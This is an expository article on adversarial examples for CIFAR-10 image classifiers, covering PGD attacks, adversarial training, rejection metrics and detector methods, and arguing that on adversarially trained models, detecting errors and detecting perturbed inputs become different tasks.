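# Rejecting adversarial examples on standardly and adversarially trained classifiers

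## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the option to reject

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Someone with access to the network can change the pixels of a picture so slightly that a person notices nothing, but the network returns a wrong label. Researchers call these pictures adversarial examples. One defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on such pictures so that it labels more of them correctly. Another is to let the network reject a picture when its label is likely to be wrong or when the picture looks tampered with. Developers can combine the two, but a rejection rule that works well on an ordinary network may work poorly on an adversarially trained one.

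Most experiments on this question use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) with 10,000 images set aside for testing. It is a toy problem by current standards, but attacks and retraining take little compute because it is small, so results on it are plentiful and easy to compare.

### The perturbation budget and the search within it

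Any definition of an attack has to limit how much the attacker can change the image, since an attacker who could repaint a horse as a ship would make "ship" the right answer. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every red, green and blue value in the image by up to 8 steps. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly.

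A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and with 17 permitted settings for each (from −8 to +8) nobody can try every combination. The attacker uses the network's own gradients. During training, a developer computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and adjusts the network's weights to bring it down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to push the loss up. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence:

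1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which tells the attacker whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or has left the valid pixel range.
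5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, y for the true label, L for the loss and Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

A common setting on CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255. Without the projection, a pixel value that moved in the same direction at every step would change by 20/255, well beyond the budget. The number in names such as PGD-10 and PGD-100 is the number of steps. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size ε.

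To test how well PGD searches for the worst perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients alone is unlikely to do much better. Their result supports this but doesn't prove it, because an isolated, much worse perturbation could still exist within the budget. Evaluators have since moved to AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes modified versions of PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that accuracy on CIFAR-10 tends to be about one percentage point higher under a 40-step PGD attack than under AutoAttack.

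### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training looks for the weights that make the average loss on unaltered data as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss that any perturbation δ within the budget can produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

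The developer approximates the attacker's inner maximization by running PGD against the current network on each batch of training images, then works on the outer minimization by updating the weights on the perturbed images with their true labels. Because the weights change with each update, every batch needs a new attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with ten PGD steps takes about nine times as much compute as a standard one. Training on attacks that need less compute can fail outright. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM perturbations with a large budget, the network overfitted to that narrow family of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

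The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation on a large network, so researchers run strong attacks and measure the share of images the model still classifies correctly. This estimate is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might fool the model on more images. The figure also means little without the budget. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, list a plain adversarially trained network with 84.62% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 78.58% under AutoAttack at 2/255 and 55.27% at 8/255.

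Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean (unaltered) images. The wide network in Mądry and colleagues' experiments reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training. With adversarial training it reached 87.3%, and 45.8% under PGD-20 at a budget of 8/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the 98 CIFAR-10 models for that budget on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, and found an average of 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy was still 7.59 points lower on average than that of standardly trained networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

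### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

Mądry and colleagues open their paper by describing adversarial examples as inputs "almost indistinguishable from natural data and yet classified incorrectly by the network". Taken literally, this definition makes a network's accuracy on adversarial examples zero. But the paper also gives nonzero accuracies on adversarial examples, such as the 45.8% above, because in its tables the term covers every input the attack produced, whether or not it fooled the network.

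Both usages are common, and papers often slide from one to the other without notice. The plainer terms are these:

- A **perturbed input** is an input that an attacker has changed within the budget, whether or not the prediction changes.
- A **successful adversarial example** is a perturbed input that the model misclassifies.

The difference between perturbed images and successful adversarial examples is central to rejection. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained one ResNet-18 standardly and another adversarially, then attacked each with PGD-10 on CIFAR-10. The standardly trained network classified 0.22% of the perturbed images correctly, so nearly all of them were successful adversarial examples. The adversarially trained network classified 53.58% correctly, so more than half of its perturbed images were not successful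 adversarial examples.

### The current record

In 2021, Pang and colleagues wrote that the best adversarially trained models could hardly exceed 67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. RobustBench's top entry from that year has 66.56% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. As of April 2026, the leaderboard's top network, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images, had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The standardly trained network at the bottom has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

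Two higher figures have been reported. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack for a large vision transformer. This is the paper's own measurement, and the model was not on the leaderboard in April 2026. The other figure is 75.28%, for MeanSparse, a method that adds an operator to Bartoldson and colleagues' network after training. Bunzel still gave that figure for the most robust CIFAR-10 model in July 2026, but it is an AutoAttack result, and an attack suited to the added operator lowers it to 73.10%. The maintainers of RobustBench invite outside attacks for this reason, and they list a "best known" robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure. The record is therefore about 74%, or perhaps 75% if Wu and colleagues' result holds up under further attack.

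Five years of work and a great deal of computation have raised robust accuracy by roughly seven or eight points. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however large the networks and datasets become. From a small study, they estimated that people also level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the perturbed images no longer look like their original label. They estimated that reaching human accuracy by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

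### Answering or refusing

Attacks can still succeed on about a quarter of images against the best available networks, so a developer may prefer that the network sometimes give no answer. A rejector consists of a score M(x), computed for each input x, and a threshold t. The system returns the classifier's label if M(x) is at least t and "don't know" otherwise. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any class. Other scores come from the network's internal features or from a second model trained for the purpose.

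A higher threshold t rejects more errors but also more correct answers. The usual way to choose t is to take labelled images that were not used in training, keep the ones the classifier gets right, and set t so that at most 5% of them score below it. The remaining 95% or more are "true positives", correctly classified images that the rejector accepts. The accuracy on all accepted inputs at this threshold is called TPR-95 accuracy.

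Suppose a classifier labels 30 images, 20 of them correctly, and the rejector gives them these scores:

| Score | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0 |

Five per cent of the 20 correctly classified images is one image, so the threshold can rise to 0.70, where the only correct image it rejects is the one at 0.45. It also rejects the four errors at 0.50. The system then answers on 25 images and gets 19 right, a TPR-95 accuracy of 76%. Without a rejector its accuracy would be 67%, and rejecting images at random would not change that on average.

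AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the rejector gives a randomly chosen correctly classified image a higher score than a randomly chosen misclassified one. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The table has 20 × 10 = 200 such pairs. Each of the ten correctly classified images at 0.90 outscores all ten errors (100 pairs), each of the nine at 0.70 outscores four errors (36 pairs), and the one at 0.45 outscores none. The AUC is therefore 136/200, or 0.68. A score with no information about errors has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUC of 1.

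Both numbers are useful because TPR-95 accuracy mixes the quality of the rejector with the quality of the classifier. If the table had 100 errors instead of ten, with the same distribution of scores, the AUC would still be 0.68, but the system would accept 60 errors along with its 19 correct answers, and TPR-95 accuracy would drop to 24%. TPR-95 accuracy also excludes refused inputs, whereas robust accuracy with detection, which *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) examines, counts refusing a perturbed input as a success.

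In a 2021 experiment, Pang and colleagues used plain confidence as the rejection score. On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, rejection at TPR-95 raised accuracy from 82.67% to 87.39% on clean images and from 53.58% to 57.23% under PGD-10. On the standardly trained network, it raised clean accuracy from 95.36% to 98.40%, but accuracy under attack fell from 0.22% to 0.18%.

That last drop suggests that the threshold was set on clean images. On 10,000 test images, 0.22% is 22 correct answers. A threshold that kept 95% of those would have left at least 21, so accuracy could not have fallen below 0.21%. A deployed system also has to set its threshold on clean images, since its operator does not have the attacker's inputs in advance. The 5% limit on lost correct answers then holds only for clean inputs, and an attack, especially an adaptive one designed with knowledge of the rejector, can push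 the loss on perturbed inputs well past it.

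## How detectors for standardly trained models work and what they assume

Confidence is a poor rejection score for a standardly trained network under attack, because an attacker can make the network assign high confidence to a wrong label. From 2017 on, researchers therefore built detectors, which look for other signs of an attack. A detector outputs a score, and adding a threshold on that score turns the detector into a rejector.

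*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) describes the idea behind most detectors, which is to attack a trained classifier's training images and find a way to tell the attacked images from the originals. The main families of detectors differ in what they compute for each image.

Most of these detectors work on features. A neural network processes a picture in layers, and each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called the picture's features at that layer. By the last hidden layer, just before the network computes its class scores, pictures of the same class usually have similar features.

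### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the idea that natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel settings. They lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, the data manifold, and an attack pushes an image off it. If the classifier labels an attacked horse "ship", its features should lie some way from those of real ships. The detector checks this in three steps:

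1. Run the image x through the classifier and record the predicted class t and the last hidden layer's features φ(x).
2. Measure the distance from φ(x) to the features of every training image of class t.
3. Turn each distance into a number that shrinks quickly as the distance grows, and add up the results.

With X_t for the set of training images of class t, the score is

$$\hat{K}(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

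The bandwidth σ sets how far away a training image can be and still add noticeably to the score. With σ = 1, three training images at distances 1, 1 and 2 give a score of about 0.75. At distances 3, 3 and 4, they give about 0.0002, and the detector would flag the input.

Feinman and colleagues recomputed the density at each step of an iterative attack on a few handwritten digits from MNIST, an older and easier dataset than CIFAR-10. The density for the true class fell while the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed. The score can therefore miss an attacked image that ends up very close to the training images of the wrong class.

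To catch such images, they also ran the network 50 times on each image, switching off a different random set of hidden units each time, and measured how much the output varied. A logistic regression combined density and variation into one score. Its AUC was 92.6% on MNIST and between 85% and 93% across several tasks. This AUC measures how well the score separates attacked images from normal and noisy ones, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly.

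### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two images can have the same density around them even when their neighbours are arranged very differently. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a normal and an adversarial point that each have 50 neighbours, at the same average distance and with the same kernel density. The paper's measure, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), separates the two points, with a value of about 1.5 for the normal one and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

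LID estimates how many dimensions the data fill around a point from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the data lie along a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it quadruples the number, and in a solid it multiplies it by eight. The estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from x to its k nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) \approx \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}.$$

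Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of about 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, all close to the largest, the LID is about 12.5.

An attack should raise this number because the attacker can change every pixel and so move the image in directions that natural variation never takes. The attacked image's neighbours then come from several manifolds, so they spread over more dimensions than any single manifold has. Ma and colleagues state that this argument assumes the perturbation succeeded. They add that if most of the neighbours came from the original manifold, the image would probably not be an adversarial example.

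The detector computes one LID value per layer, choosing neighbours from a random batch of training images. A batch of 100 images and 20 neighbours can be enough. A small classifier trained on attacked and unattacked images then uses the values to decide whether an image was attacked. Ma and colleagues found that attacked images had clearly higher LID than normal ones and that the gap widened in deeper layers. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, reported that LID was ineffective on examples crafted against a different network.

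### Gaussian models of each class

Kernel density compares an image with every training image of the predicted class. A Gaussian model replaces those images with a summary: the average feature vector of each class and a covariance matrix, which records how widely the features spread in each direction and how they vary together. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), by Lee and colleagues, gives the best-known version. For layer ℓ, with features f_ℓ(x), class averages μ_{ℓ,c} and one covariance matrix Σ_ℓ for all classes, the score is

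$$M_\ell(x) = \max_c\; -\big(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\,\big(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big).$$

Apart from the minus sign, the expression is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the features usually vary. Suppose the features of a class typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 unit in another. An image 10 units from the average in the first direction has a squared distance of 1, which is unremarkable, but one 10 units away in the second direction has a squared distance of 100. Taking the maximum selects the nearest class, even if the classifier predicts another one.

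The method first shifts every pixel by a small step that brings the image's features closer to the nearest class. It then scores the shifted image at each layer and combines the scores in a weighted sum. Developers set the weights by fitting a logistic regression on images they know to be anomalous, as Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) explain in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*.

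Other Gaussian detectors need no attacked images for training. One is I-defender, described in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), which fits a separate mixture of Gaussians to the features of each class's clean images. It flags an image when the probability of its features is below a threshold set for the predicted class.

### Comparing predictions on a simplified image

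Other detectors test whether the prediction stays the same after a harmless change to the image, without using the features. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), by Xu, Evans and Qi, is based on the observation that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker more ways to perturb them. The detector removes some of this detail and runs the classifier on both the original and the simplified image. It can remove detail by reducing the number of levels per colour channel, which often rounds away a small perturbation, or by replacing each pixel value with the median of the values around it.

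The detector accepts the image if the two predictions are similar and rejects it if they differ substantially. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports detection accuracies of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against the Carlini/Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label.

Feature squeezing depends on the attack having changed the prediction. If the classifier gives a perturbed image of a cat nearly the same probabilities as the original image, and squeezing doesn't change them either, the detector finds no disagreement between the predictions before and after squeezing.

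### A trained detector network

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, left the choice of signal to a second neural network. Their procedure on CIFAR-10 was:

1. Train a 32-layer classifier on clean images in the usual way. It reached 91.3% accuracy on clean test images.
2. Attack every training image to get one perturbed copy of each.
3. Give every original the label 0 and every perturbed copy the label 1.
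4. Freeze the classifier's weights, attach a small convolutional network to one of its layers, and train that network to predict the label.

The detector takes the classifier's features at that layer as input and outputs the estimated probability that the image is adversarial. A middle layer worked best for most attacks. Its features are already abstract and still have the full spatial resolution.

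The attacks used small ℓ∞ budgets, from 1/255 to 4/255. The detector still classified more than 80% of images correctly (50% is chance) for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% for every attack that reduced it below 10%. Larger budgets generally made the attack more damaging and easier to detect.

On ten ImageNet classes, with larger images and a different classifier, detection accuracy was 85% or more in all settings but one, where the detector stayed at chance. Another detector, trained on the same attack with three times the budget, reached 78% in that setting, so the perturbations did leave a signal that the first detector had failed to learn.

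A detector's performance on other attacks depended on which attack it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on an iterative attack also recognized the weaker single-step attack, but one trained on the single-step attack did poorly on the iterative one. Raghuram and colleagues similarly criticize supervised detectors in general for needing a broad sample of known attacks and often failing on new ones.

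### How researchers labelled the images

Metzen and colleagues label every clean image 0 and every perturbed copy 1, whether or not the classifier labels the image correctly. Their main test uses the same labels on a shuffled set containing every test image and its perturbed copy. A detector trained and tested this way does perturbation detection, which means it decides whether someone has altered the image.

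Feinman and colleagues, and later Ma and colleagues, added noisy images to the original and attacked ones. For every attacked image, Ma and colleagues made a copy of the same original with random noise of the same size as the attack. They labelled the originals and noisy copies as negative and the attacked images as positive. They reasoned that a network should tolerate random noise, so a detector should not flag it. The detector therefore has to distinguish an attacker's changes from random changes of the same size. However, an attacked image would still count as positive even if the attack failed.

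Unsupervised detectors are trained without attacked images. Raghuram and colleagues propose one and set its threshold to reject a chosen small share of natural images, such as 1%. They, too, measure its success on attacked images.

On a standardly trained classifier, labels for whether an image was perturbed served nearly as well as labels for whether the prediction was wrong would have. For the standardly trained ResNet-18 in Pang and colleagues' 2021 experiment, the two labels differ on only 486 of 20,000 images (2.4%): 464 of the 10,000 clean test images, which the network misclassifies, and 22 of their perturbed copies, which it classifies correctly. A perfect perturbation detector would be right about errors on the other 97.6%, so a developer had little reason to ask whether the prediction was wrong.

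The original papers rely on the same equivalence. Feinman and colleagues assume that an attack typically produces an image that is both off the manifold and misclassified. Raghuram and colleagues describe earlier methods that compute a separate confidence score for each prediction and treat an input with a low score as an anomaly, because a low score indicates a probable error.

The two kinds of label matched less closely when the attack was weak. One attack left Metzen and colleagues' classifier with just under 30% accuracy, so almost 3,000 of 10,000 perturbed images were labeled 1 even though the classifier predicted them correctly. Together with the 870 errors on clean images, these would make the two kinds of label disagree on up to 19% of the test set.

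### Detectors that look for misclassified inputs

Some detectors define their target as misclassification. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCheck*, measure what they call the local gradient, which is how much the score of the predicted class would change if the output of one layer changed slightly. With φ_i(x) for the output of layer i and y^c for the score of the predicted class c, it is

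$$\mu_i(x) = \frac{\partial y^{c}}{\partial \varphi_i(x)}.$$

In one layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, attacked images had values up to a thousand times as large as those of clean images. Images that the classifier mislabelled because of random noise also had large values.

They therefore trained the detector without using any attack. They added random noise to clean images until the classifier mislabelled them, then trained a small network to separate the local gradients of the clean images (label 0, "benign") from those of the noisy ones (label 1, "misclassified"). For CIFAR-10 they list 10 benign and 200 misclassified training examples. When they replaced the noisy images with images from two specific attacks, the detection rate stayed above 97%, which supports their view that different ways of causing an error produce similar local gradients.

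On a VGG19 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, AdvCheck caught 98% to 100% of misclassified images under each of eight attacks. It also caught up to 97% of errors that involved no attacker, in a test with 500 training images that the classifier got wrong and 500 images with simulated weather. Competing detectors, including LID, caught about 70% of these errors on average. The choice of detection target can contribute to such a gap, though AdvCheck also uses a different signal from its competitors.

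These figures come from conditions that favour the detector. The PGD attack had a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76/255, which is more than nine times the usual 8/255. All attacks also started from training images. When an attacker tried to imitate the local gradients of clean images, detection was between 82% and 96%, but the attacker had only ten iterations.

The detection rate is also a fraction of the misclassified images only, so it leaves out perturbed images that the classifier still labels correctly. This matters little for PGD, which fooled the VGG19 classifier on 99.90% of images. But AutoAttack fooled another CIFAR-10 classifier on only 70.80%, and neither the detection rate nor the accuracy on clean images measures how many of the remaining 29% AdvCheck would reject.

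GraN, a detector from 2020, had the same target before AdvCheck. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe it as assuming that misclassified inputs have larger gradients than correctly classified ones.

### Adversarial training of the detector

A detector is itself a neural network or a formula with gradients, so an attacker who knows it can attack it along with the classifier. Metzen and colleagues tried this in 2017. Their attacker raised a weighted sum of two losses,

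$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{\mathrm{cls}}(x, y) + \sigma\,J_{\mathrm{det}}(x, 1),$$

where J_cls is the classifier's loss on the true label y and J_det is the detector's loss on the label "adversarial". The weight σ (unrelated to the bandwidth above) sets how much effort goes into fooling the detector. With a budget of only 1/255 and σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the original detector fell close to chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%.

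They then trained a new detector on such attacks, generating new ones for every batch, and left the classifier unchanged. The detector's accuracy stayed above 70% at every σ. Yin and colleagues note that stronger adaptive attacks later made this detector much less effective too.

Metzen and colleagues had to change their test labels for this experiment because, as σ approaches 1, the attacker tries only to fool the detector and can do so by leaving the image unchanged. They dropped every attacked image that the classifier still labelled correctly and compared clean images only with successful adversarial examples.

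Yin and colleagues developed adversarially trained detectors further. They put one detector h_k behind each class k of an ordinary classifier. If the classifier labels an image "cat", the cat detector scores it, and the system rejects it if the score is below a threshold. The developer trains each detector to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\setminus k}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(h_k(x+\delta),0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_k}\Big[L\big(h_k(x),1\big)\Big].$$

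D_k is the set of clean images of class k, D_{∖k} is the set of images of all other classes, and S is the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximum has the same role as in adversarial training of a classifier, except that the attacker raises the detector's loss. The cat detector is thus trained to separate clean cats from images of other classes, such as dogs and ships, that PGD has altered to pass as cats.

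With this arrangement, the labelling question does not arise in training. The attacked images used to train the cat detector all belong to other classes, so the label "cat" would be wrong for every one of them, and none is a perturbed cat that the classifier still calls a cat. In testing, Yin and colleagues had to make the choice explicit, because some perturbed images did not fool the classifier. They counted an accepted image as a detector failure only if the classifier had mislabelled it.

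On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the two detectors with reported figures had AUCs of 0.923 and 0.955 under the 40-step attack used in training. A 500-step attack lowered them only to 0.920 and 0.950. In a variant, the detectors also classified the images, with the system returning the class whose detector gave the highest score. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images, an attacker needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.5 (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1) to get past this variant, compared with 1.1 for the best earlier detector. The main drawback is that each of the ten classes needs its own adversarially trained network.

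Adversarially training a detector is different from putting a detector on an adversarially trained classifier. In Yin and colleagues' design with an ordinary classifier, adversarial training changes only the detectors' weights. The classifier can keep the clean accuracy of standard training but is still easy to fool, so the detectors have to stop nearly every attack. When the threshold was loose enough for the combined system to match an ordinary classifier on clean images, the system's error on perturbed images rose significantly. Adversarially training the classifier changes its own weights. It then loses some clean accuracy but labels many perturbed images correctly, and a detector behind it receives those images along with the ones that fooled it.

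## Why catching altered inputs and catching errors become different tasks

Pang and colleagues observe that most earlier detectors aim to reject adversarial examples. Standardly trained models usually misclassify these examples, so researchers associated "adversarial" with "misclassified" by default. The association fails for an adversarially trained model, which classifies more than half of its perturbed inputs correctly on CIFAR-10. They conclude that it is more reasonable to reject an input because the model will misclassify it than because someone has altered it.

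*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines adversarial examples as "inputs that are close to natural inputs but classified incorrectly". Under this definition, a detector raises a false alarm if it flags an altered input that the classifier still labels correctly.

A detector that targets errors also has to handle images that nobody has attacked. Pang and colleagues count errors from any cause, including attacks, ordinary corruption such as fog or blur, and clean images that are hard to classify. Researchers who don't consider attackers call this task misclassification detection. *RAT* (2025) proposes a score for this task called the robust radius, roughly how far an input has to move before the prediction changes. The method estimates this distance by running FGSM, an attack, on the input, even if the image is clean.

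Pang and colleagues' argument assumes that rejection is meant to keep wrong labels from reaching the user. If so, rejecting an image that the classifier labels correctly achieves nothing, however much someone has tampered with it. The argument doesn't establish that errors are easier to detect than alterations, and they may well be harder, since a misclassified image that nobody altered need not contain the traces that tampering can leave.

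### Right and wrong answers on 20,000 images

Suppose a test set contains the 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images and a PGD-10 copy of each. The table converts Pang and colleagues' four accuracies for their two ResNet-18 networks into counts on this set. These counts and the figures derived from them are calculated from the accuracies, not measured on a real detector.

| | Standard training: right | Standard training: wrong | Adversarial training: right | Adversarial training: wrong |
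|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clean images | 9,536 | 464 | 8,267 | 1,733 |
| 10,000 perturbed images | 22 | 9,978 | 5,358 | 4,642 |

A perfect perturbation detector rejects every perturbed image and no clean ones. On the standardly trained model, it rejects 22 correct answers and accepts 464 errors. On the adversarially trained model, it rejects 5,358 correct answers and accepts 1,733 errors, 27% of that model's total. Treating every perturbed image as an error and every clean image as correct is right for 97.6% of images on the standardly trained model, but for 64.5% (12,909 of 20,000) on the adversarially trained one, where coin flips would be right for about 50%.

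With A for accuracy on clean images and R for accuracy on their perturbed copies, the agreement on an even mix is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(A + 1 - R).$$

Adversarial training lowers A and raises R, and both changes reduce the agreement. Of the 33-point difference between the two models, about 6 points come from additional clean errors and about 27 from perturbed images that the model now gets right. For a classifier that never made a mistake, A and R would both be 1 and the agreement would be 50%. The detector would then reject half of the images, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly.

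A perfect perturbation detector would also remove the reason for adversarial training, because it would reject every image on which the training helps. The system would answer only on clean images, where the standardly trained model gives 9,536 correct answers and the adversarially trained one gives 8,267. Adversarial training would therefore take far more computation and produce 1,269 fewer correct answers. With a perfect error detector, the adversarially trained model gives more correct answers than the standardly trained one, 13,625 compared with 9,558, and neither gives a wrong answer.

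### The same detector's AUC

AUC shows how well a perturbation detector would rank errors below correct answers. A perfect one gives only two scores, high for clean images and low for perturbed ones, so many comparisons end in a tie, and a tie counts as half. Let a be the share of the model's correct answers that fall on clean images and b the share of its errors that fall on perturbed images. Then

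$$\mathrm{AUC} = ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b).$$

For the standardly trained model, a is 9,536/9,558 and b is 9,978/10,442, which gives an AUC of about 0.98. For the adversarially trained model, a is 8,267/13,625 and b is 4,642/6,375, which gives an AUC of about 0.67.

If every image in the test set is perturbed, a is 0 and b is 1, so the AUC is exactly 0.5 for either model. The detector gives every image the same low score, so it can't rank them. Pang and colleagues report AUC separately for clean images and for each attack, so a perfect perturbation detector would get 0.5 in every one of their results. A low AUC there shows that a score fails to find errors, but not how well it detects perturbations.

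The proportion of attacked images also matters. If only 1% of 10,000 inputs are perturbed, the standardly trained model makes about 459 errors on clean images and 100 on perturbed ones, so a perfect perturbation detector would catch 18% of its errors. The adversarially trained model makes about 1,716 errors on clean images and 46 on perturbed ones, so the detector would catch under 3%. On standardly trained models, catching perturbed inputs is therefore nearly the same as catching errors only when attacks are common in the test set, as they are in most detector papers.

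### Other datasets and stronger classifiers

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, clean errors cause more of the disagreement between the two tasks than failed attacks do. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) reports 56.15% clean accuracy and 28.38% accuracy under PGD-20 for a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training. At those rates, on 10,000 clean and 10,000 perturbed images, a perfect perturbation detector would reject 2,838 correct answers and accept 4,385 errors. Its decisions would match those of a perfect error detector on 63.9% of the images, close to the CIFAR-10 figure, and its AUC for detecting errors would be about 0.64.

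Since 2021, better adversarial training has increased the number of correct answers that a perfect detector of altered inputs would discard. For the network at the top of RobustBench in April 2026, the same calculation gives 7,371 discarded correct answers and only 632 accepted errors on clean inputs, so the two tasks agree on 60.0% of inputs.

In Mądry and colleagues' 2017 experiments, an adversarially trained MNIST network came close to the ideal case, with 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they list, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. If that attack were applied to all 10,000 test images, a detector that caught every perturbed image would reject 8,930 correctly classified digits to stop 1,070 errors.

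### How researchers have counted failed attacks

Several researchers separated failed attacks from successful ones before Pang and colleagues made their argument. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a classifier with an extra output class for adversarial inputs. An attacked image is "recovered" if the model assigns it to its original class, "detected" if the model assigns it to the extra class, and an "error" otherwise. Recovered images do not count against the defence. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) likewise counts an attack on a system with a detector as successful only if it both changes the prediction and evades detection.

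*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) turns this rule into a measure. The usual true positive rate, the share of attacked images that the detector flags, is insufficient on its own because unsuccessful adversarial examples "do not have to be detected". The paper proposes the undetected rate, the share of attacks that are both successful and undetected. For N perturbed images x′ᵢ with true labels yᵢ, a classifier f, and a detector that flags images whose score d is above θ, it is

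$$R_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i)\neq y_i \;\text{and}\; d(x'_i)\le\theta\big].$$

The adversarially trained ResNet-18 misclassifies 4,642 of the 10,000 perturbed images. A detector that flags only those errors has a true positive rate of 46%, while one that flags all 10,000 images has a true positive rate of 100%. Both have an undetected rate of zero. Flagging correctly classified perturbed images therefore raises the true positive rate but doesn't change the undetected rate.

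Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, express the same relation from the defender's side. Their system succeeds on a perturbed image if the classifier is right or the detector flags it, so

$$\text{system robust accuracy} = \text{classifier's robust accuracy} + \Pr(\text{flagged and misclassified}).$$

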